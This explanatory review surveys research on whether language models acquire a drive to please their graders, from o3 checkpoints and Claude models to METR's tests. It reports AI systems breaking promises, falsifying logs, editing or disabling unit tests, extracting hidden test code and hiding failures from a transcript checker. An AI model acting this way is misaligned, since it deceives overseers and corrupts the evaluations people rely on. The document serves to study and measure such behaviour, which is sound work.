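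When the researchers asked outright about the grader's preferences, every checkpoint answered almost perfectly. While coding, however, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often than the early one. On the ten added sets, it did so in about 11% of its longest attempts, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model correctly recalled at least one preference and got none wrong. The grader's average gaps still grew, with probabilities of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of the ten added sets, and none on several, so the comparison depends on very few early examples.

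In the four original sets, the models' reasoning mentioned what the grader wanted, but almost never what users or the leadership wanted or what EU law required. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks, but not that the leadership preferred double ones, and it used single ones. A model that recalls only one side of a conflict isn't knowingly choosing between the two sides. It might treat the grader's preference as evidence of what good code looks like, which is the kind of belief transfer that the contrast was meant to rule out.

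Selective memory may be a sign of the drive. After learning about both authorities, the leadership-pleasing model organism correctly said what EU law preferred only 27% of the time, while a copy that had learned only about EU law was right every time. Models may therefore best recall the preferences that matter to them. Alternatively, programming tasks may simply bring graders to mind. The researchers suggest testing this by pitting the grader against PEP 8, the official style guide for Python, but they haven't done so.

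### Breaking a promise

Because quotation marks are trivial, Højmark and colleagues ran a second experiment on honesty. The model has to write code and needs a file-editing tool to finish. To get the necessary access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards completing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and broke it. We calculated the log-odds gaps ourselves from these rounded rates.

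| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time in the first condition and 9% in the second, a difference in log-odds of log(0.87/0.13) − log(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21. Its odds of breaking the promise were therefore about 68 times as high in the first condition, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. The same pattern appeared in another task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

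A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have led both copies of the late checkpoint to break the promise, and a fixed habit of honesty would have led both to keep it. A model that served OpenAI's leadership would have broken it more often in the second condition. The late checkpoint instead behaved as a general drive toward reward predicts. This is the study's strongest evidence for such a drive because the model gave up honesty, not just a style of quotation mark. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but it reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass and broke the promise.

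The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and almost all of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This makes sense if the model already assumed that graders reward completion.

The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both of its copies broke the promise much less often than the original did. The researchers suspect that training on documents that discuss honesty at length made the model more honest in general. An effect shared by both copies cancels out in the simplified calculation, but it may not cancel exactly in a real model. The early gap of 0.75 is therefore less reliable than the late gap for measuring a trend.

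### Two models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models supplied by Redwood Research, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both had already gone through reinforcement learning on coding tasks and had learned to pass by editing the unit tests.

On the short Python problems, the original gpt-oss-120b wrote comprehensions an average of 33 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them than when the opposing authority did. In the version that had learned to cheat, this gap was 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The difference between the two models matches Redwood's impression that training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b. Results on the other tasks were mostly in the same direction, but Kimi's gaps on the promise task were small or negative. Kimi almost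 never caught errors on that task, whatever it believed about anyone's preferences, so error catching, one of the three features measured, provided little information.

The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had practiced. A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't make a model build lists differently when it comes to believe its grader rewards something different, so the result supports a general drive. The original gpt-oss-120b, a public model, also showed a grader gap, so the gap isn't confined to unreleased checkpoints.

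*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, studies what appear to be the same two models and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It describes training gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied exploitable coding tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned specific tricks and only a weak drive to use them. They argue that a general drive should make a model better at gaming almost any task where it can gain reward. Instead, the models got much better at gaming tasks that resembled their training or had obvious scoring, and improved much less on others.

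In one maze task, for example, a model could have found the reward function by looking through the files. The few times it looked, it exploited what it found, but it often didn't try very hard. In other tasks it tried the first exploit it thought of and stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that the models may have lacked the skill to do better, that a slight penalty on long outputs may have discouraged exploring, and that the training may have been too weak. The Kimi model in particular started out less inclined to cheat, and the researchers had trouble finding good training settings for it.

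The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two tests measure different things. Højmark and colleagues give the model a belief about the grader and check whether it acts on that belief, which takes the model almost no effort. In the maze, the model has to find out for itself what the grader rewards. A model could readily act on such beliefs but make little effort to form them. It would be a reward-seeker by the definition used here, though its drive toward reward would be weak.

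There is also evidence that the gpt-oss-120b model acquired narrow habits. Yudelson and Ivanov had designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but the model found one that did. It replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. If training had continued, the model might have come to rely on this trick, and the variety of tasks would then have given it little reason to think about graders. Højmark and colleagues found another apparent habit when they asked their cheating gpt-oss-120b model what users preferred in an ordinary chat. In 23 of 96 replies it gave no usable answer, typically because it was trying to search for files or web pages that didn't exist. Searching for information about the grader had presumably been rewarded in training.

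### How deep the implanted beliefs go

The method depends on the models believing what they read. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 attempts for signs of doubt and found one in which a model considered that the information might be a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that the models wrote down.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model seemed convinced, since it defended the idea in debates and approved of its own exploits. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit unit tests, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, such as framing a colleague. If the model had really believed that such exploits were acceptable, the training should not have had this effect. But it became more misaligned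 than models that had never read the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Saying in the training prompt that exploits were acceptable did prevent the problem.

Jose and Stastny also found that documents could influence later training when they created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance. Their explanation is that documents are good at adding associations but poor at overriding existing ones. If so, this limitation should matter little for the experiments on coding style, because models presumably had no firm prior belief about whether graders like double quotation marks. It matters more for the honesty experiment, where a model has to accept that its grader prefers an honest failure to a finished task. Even there, the belief clearly had some effect, cutting the late checkpoint's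 promise-breaking to 9%. Jose and Stastny's result doesn't contradict the July findings, because they tested how a belief affects later training rather than immediate behavior.

Models can also learn something other than what the documents were meant to teach. *11 open empirical problems* describes an attempt to convince Kimi K2.5 that its developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes concluded that they had already erased them, and did badly because it thought it was no longer smart enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. If the method showed no reward-seeking in a new model, it would be hard to tell whether the model had none or the documents had failed.

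### How far the results reach

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run of one model. The checkpoints from that run had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. Most of the tasks were short, and recall was least reliable in complex ones, which are closer to the long projects that people now give to AI agents. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although Apollo has released its documents for others to use. Neither of the two main published challenges, discussed above, repeats the experiment on o3.

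Every result fits both a model that wants its grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems* guesses that current models are mostly of the first kind, and proposes testing this by changing a different belief, namely whether the grader has any power over what the model wants later. A model that seeks approval only as a means should stop trying to please a grader it believes can't affect its other goals, while a model that wants approval for its own sake should carry on.

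## What models say and do about graders in ordinary training

The later o3 checkpoints used in the belief-change experiments had already drawn attention because they wrote so much about how their answers would be scored. Training on invented documents had not caused this. Developers can look for this kind of reasoning in any training run, but it is hard to interpret because a model can think about its grader without trying to please it. A model can also please its grader without writing anything about it.

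### Grader reasoning during o3's training

The most detailed account is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story its task presents. This includes reasoning about graders, such as what hidden tests might check, and about monitors, such as whether anyone will notice a forbidden tool. The reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested or is wrong about what earns reward.

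An automated monitor read o3's written reasoning and flagged the samples that contained metagaming. The samples came from the model's capabilities training, before any safety training. The model faced difficult engineering tasks from OpenAI and a set of alignment tests. One test pushes the model to falsify a log, and another gives it an impossible coding task to see whether it claims to have finished.

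Metagaming became more common on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks. Remarks that a scenario looked like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests, which OpenAI had not trained the model on, but stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked. So it probably became more inclined to think about evaluation rather than better at recognizing it.

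On the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. How much the model reasoned about being evaluated also depended on the consequences of its score. In one test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. It reasoned increasingly about being evaluated as training continued, but this increase disappeared when the researchers changed the rule so that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. A general habit of mentioning tests would have shown up in both versions.

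The later checkpoints also searched their working environment for a grader that they assumed was there. They increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario. Spotting these terms took extensive manual reading, and a simple search for "reward" would have missed some of the reasoning.

This growth is what the argument from breadth predicts if thinking about graders helps on many tasks. Such thinking may have helped in ways other than revealing exploits, because successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks during this period. For example, a coding model that reasons about what the hidden tests check might then handle empty inputs properly and earn more reward by doing better work. The reasoning also did not reliably change what the model did. On a test of power-seeking, the model considered more and more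 theories of what would be rewarded, while its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no clear net change.

Højmark and colleagues also gave the same checkpoints tasks designed to elicit reward-seeking directly, and explicit signs of it did not rise along with metagaming. They think the drive grew but metagaming distorted the measurement, since a model that suspects it is being tested for reward-seeking may change its answer. One late checkpoint, for instance, considered siding with OpenAI's leadership "even if it reduces grade". The explanation is reasonable, but only because their belief-change results independently support it.

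### A grading hint that contradicts the user

The alignment tests left it unclear whether the model cared about its grade or was just trying to work out whether the scenario was real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a companion to the metagaming study, removes that ambiguity with a very short task. Answering with an odd number would violate the user's instruction, but a field that looks like grading data suggests that it would earn reward. The "gaming rate" is the share of answers that are odd numbers.

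The late checkpoint consistently had a higher gaming rate than either the early checkpoint or the production version of o3, which had also gone through safety training. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the rates considerably but not this pattern. Other variations tested possible explanations:

| Change to the prompt | What the late checkpoint did |
|---|---|
| The field is called "score" or "grade" instead of "reward" | Followed the hint, more often than earlier in training |
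| The field is called "cost" or "loss" | Did not follow the hint |
| The hint is written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable | Decoded it by reasoning alone, then followed it |
| The prompt says that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted | Still followed it some of the time |
| The prompt says that a given share of answers will be audited | Showed some sensitivity to the share, but sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain |
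| The prompt says that a human will read the reasoning behind any violation | Still followed it some of the time |

The result for "cost" and "loss" is the most informative because the late checkpoint responded to whether the number was something to raise or lower. A habit of obeying any conspicuous hint would have produced odd numbers whatever the field was called. The checkpoint's effort to decode the hint is also evidence against a shallow reflex.

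A model could follow the hint for a more innocent reason, because it took the grading field as the developers' more exact statement of what they wanted. This is the problem of belief transfer again. That reading is much less plausible when the prompt calls the behavior unwanted, yet the behavior didn't disappear under those prompts. However, a bare request for a number with a grading field attached looks like little more than a puzzle about grading. The test is much better evidence of how the model resolves such a conflict than of how often it would see one in someone's spreadsheet.

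Readers disagreed about whether the late checkpoint wanted reward for its own sake. One argued that only a model close to wanting that would take such obvious bait, because a schemer would avoid revealing its misalignment. A researcher on the project replied that the model often didn't think it was revealing anything. It might convince itself that nobody would check, or that the exploit was intended. When the prompt threatened human review, it often decided the threat was a bluff because the dataset must be so large. Developers also rarely respond to such minor misbehavior with extensive retraining, so a model that wanted reward as a means to something else would risk little by taking the bait. The researcher doubted that this checkpoint had a coherent long-term goal, but only because it wasn't capable enough to pursue one.

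### Whether safety training removed the tendency

The production version of o3 followed the grading hint less often than the late checkpoint, but the alignment tests show that safety training had very uneven effects. This is how often metagaming appeared before and after it:

| Test | Late checkpoint | Production o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Underperforming to avoid a bad consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% |
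| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

On the log test, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired a better motive or had learned to behave well on that test and stop writing about oversight. On the underperformance test, the model took misaligned actions more often, up from 1.7% to 10.8%, apparently in part to avoid restrictions on its deployment or abilities. A simple drive to score well on the questions would have lowered that rate.

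Safety training can leave a general drive toward reward in place. By the time it begins, the model already reasons about graders often. When the model loses reward because it misjudged the new grader's criteria, it can correct that belief and keep the motive. Acquiring a concern for users would earn the same reward but require a larger change.

The researchers also saw reasoning about reward increase again when OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, although they had not studied this in depth. This would happen if safety training had only masked the tendency, but it might also happen if the model had lost the tendency and could easily relearn it. A researcher who worked on the toy environment said only that safety training had not *completely* removed the tendency. When production o3 declined the hint, it wrote at length about possibly being in an alignment test, but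 nobody had yet checked whether those thoughts caused it to decline.

Observed rates of metagaming in real use are very low. Automated flagging followed by manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations inside OpenAI, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The figures come from different models and use different units, so they can't be compared with each other or with the test results. They also leave out any cases the automated monitor missed.

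The low rates suggest that explicit thoughts of a grader rarely influence replies to customers. They are weaker evidence about the underlying motive, because most conversations contain little to suggest a grader. A drive that becomes active only when a task looks graded would rarely show up in these conversations, but it could still matter on a long coding job with a test suite.

### Spoken and unspoken grader reasoning in Claude

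Anthropic found a similar trend in a different family of models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes growing speculation about graders as the most concerning trend in that model's training. Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. Sometimes, because of its assumptions about the grader, it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

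The model sometimes reasoned about a grader even when the task never mentioned grading. When asked to schedule a social media post for a business, it listed what "the grader" would probably check, such as the absence of hashtags. In another task, it had to schedule a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about this, it guessed that the grader's clock might show an earlier date. The model may have inferred that these weren't ordinary customers from a computer with only one usable application, or from an unusually wordy request.

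The guess about the clock is better evidence of reward-seeking than the check for hashtags. Checking the post also serves the user, who had asked for no hashtags. But someone trying to help a real user would have reason to ask about an impossible date. Both examples come from early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model.

Anthropic also looked for reasoning about graders that the model never wrote down. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each. A second network translated each recording into a short description, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether the description concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the method detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose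 prompts discussed grading, the awareness seemed aimed at gaming the grader.

Sampling could make the 5% figure too low or too high. If the model thinks about a grader at 1% of the points in an episode, fifty random samples will catch this only about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the model never thinks about a grader but the method wrongly flags one description in a thousand, about 5% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will contain a false alarm. Anthropic has some evidence from other experiments that the awareness is real, but doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

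The trend did not lead to worse behavior overall, as Opus 4.8 misled users less than its predecessors did. However, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reviewed a draft of the assessment at Anthropic's request and noted that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

One incident from internal use shows how flexible the behavior can be. A language model was checking whether Opus 4.8 had finished a coding job, and kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and found that the checker saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. It decided that the checker was wrong about its solution, stopped writing the word "failed", and planned to generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. Such incidents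 were very rare. A fixed trick is a poor explanation for this one, because the grader was new and Opus 4.8 had found out for itself how it worked. But Opus 4.8 apparently believed that its work was good, so it may have wanted to finish the job more than to get the checker's approval.

Anthropic's next major model came in two versions with the same weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that grader awareness increased during training, varied between groups of coding tasks and was lower in deployment settings. Anthropic also altered the model's internal activity to suppress its representation of grader awareness, a method called steering, and this changed how Mythos 5 communicated on coding tasks.

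A writing style that depends on an internal representation of a grader isn't purely a reflex. One commentator nevertheless saw the result as partial support for the theory that models learn stock phrases that please automated judges and then use them everywhere out of habit. Such a model can keep using a phrase even after users convince it that they dislike the phrase. On this view, the suppressed representation might only be an association between that style and AIs that write for judges. Both accounts could be partly right if representing a judge triggers phrases that the model no longer adapts to its reader.

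A separate experiment shows why steering results need cautious interpretation. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a steering direction in Qwen3.6-27B, built by comparing prompts that tell the model to expect automated grading with prompts that tell it to expect a human grader. Steering along this direction substantially affected violent actions, falsehoods and reward hacking in safety tests. The researchers were confident in the effect but unsure how to interpret it. Because the steering affected so many behaviors at once, it could be altering the character the model plays, and not just its belief about who will score the answer.

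### Cheating on METR's tasks

The evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is more about what the model does than what it writes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the time a person needs to complete software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software.

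In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The cheating was frequent enough to make the measurement almost meaningless:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
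| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model had to find out how each task was scored, not just enter a familiar answer, so these exploits are evidence of a fairly general skill at gaming graders and a readiness to use it. They don't show whether the model would have followed a grader with different preferences. Software tasks with hidden tests are also probably close to what it trained on. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions affected how often the model cheated.

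METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more if a future model cheated much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

### Whether talk of graders is just good inference

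A reader of *RL Creates Split Personas*, an essay arguing that models may behave as different characters in different contexts, notes that smart students write exam solutions in the form that earns marks. We should therefore expect some awareness of graders, perhaps even in models that have had no reinforcement learning.

In 2026 one critic of the metagaming study objected to the concept itself, arguing that whether a grader lies "outside the scenario" depends on what the prompt's author intended. Two people might write the same coding task, one hoping that the model thinks only about the code and the other wanting it to consider how the work will be assessed, since this helps define a good job. The model has only the text, so it can't work out which was intended without thinking about the author.

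The critic's main example is a transcript in which the late o3 checkpoint had to say whether a passage was part of a process developers use to oversee its behavior. The model speculated at length about who had written the question and which dataset it came from, but it is hard to see how else it could have answered.

One of the study's researchers accepted that the definition needs improvement and that the example needed more explanation. The study had included it to show how tangled such reasoning can get, not as a typical case. Other examples are clearer. In one test, the instructions told the model not to use code for its calculations. The model considered breaking the rule, noted that someone might see it running the code, and decided to comply. The task didn't require it to consider being caught, and the instruction alone should have been reason enough to comply.

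Imitation probably explains some of the vocabulary. In its reasoning, o3 uses "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. It used the word more often than "OpenAI" on the five tests the study examined most closely. It presumably picked this up from writing about AI. But imitation doesn't explain why grader reasoning became more common during training aimed at capabilities, or why it depended on whether a high score would block deployment.

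Models can also use reasoning about the grader as an excuse. They occasionally work out correctly how a task will be scored, then later decide that the grader must want them to break an explicit rule. The model may have decided to break the rule before it formed this belief, and the belief may have had little effect on that decision.

The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and mainly disputes how widely they do so. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests, did not seem to cheat in the critic's daily programming work, and it was very good at open-ended discussions of software design. The critic proposes that models pursue reward flexibly when a situation looks like a graded exercise and behave quite differently when it doesn't. The annoying habits that remain in ordinary use would then be reflexes left over from training. Højmark and colleagues allow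 for a similar mixture by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

Personal experience is weak evidence about rare behavior, and other users report more trouble. One asked coding agents to keep working until several hundred tests passed, and the agents disabled some tests and hard-coded the answers to others. The job resembled a graded exercise, but it also ran for hours without supervision, which might explain the cheating equally well. The critic suggests testing this by giving a model the same task twice, once as a conversation and once with a visible score. In the critic's informal trials, models fixated on the number when a score was visible and produced better work when the same criteria were presented as guidance.

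Even a clean result would not rule out a drive toward reward. Developers also train models on realistic conversations, with graders that apply complicated criteria. A reward-seeker might conclude that the best way to score well in these settings is to be honestly helpful, and so behave as well as a model without the drive. The belief-change method could distinguish the two if researchers implanted beliefs about how graders score ordinary advice instead of Python style.
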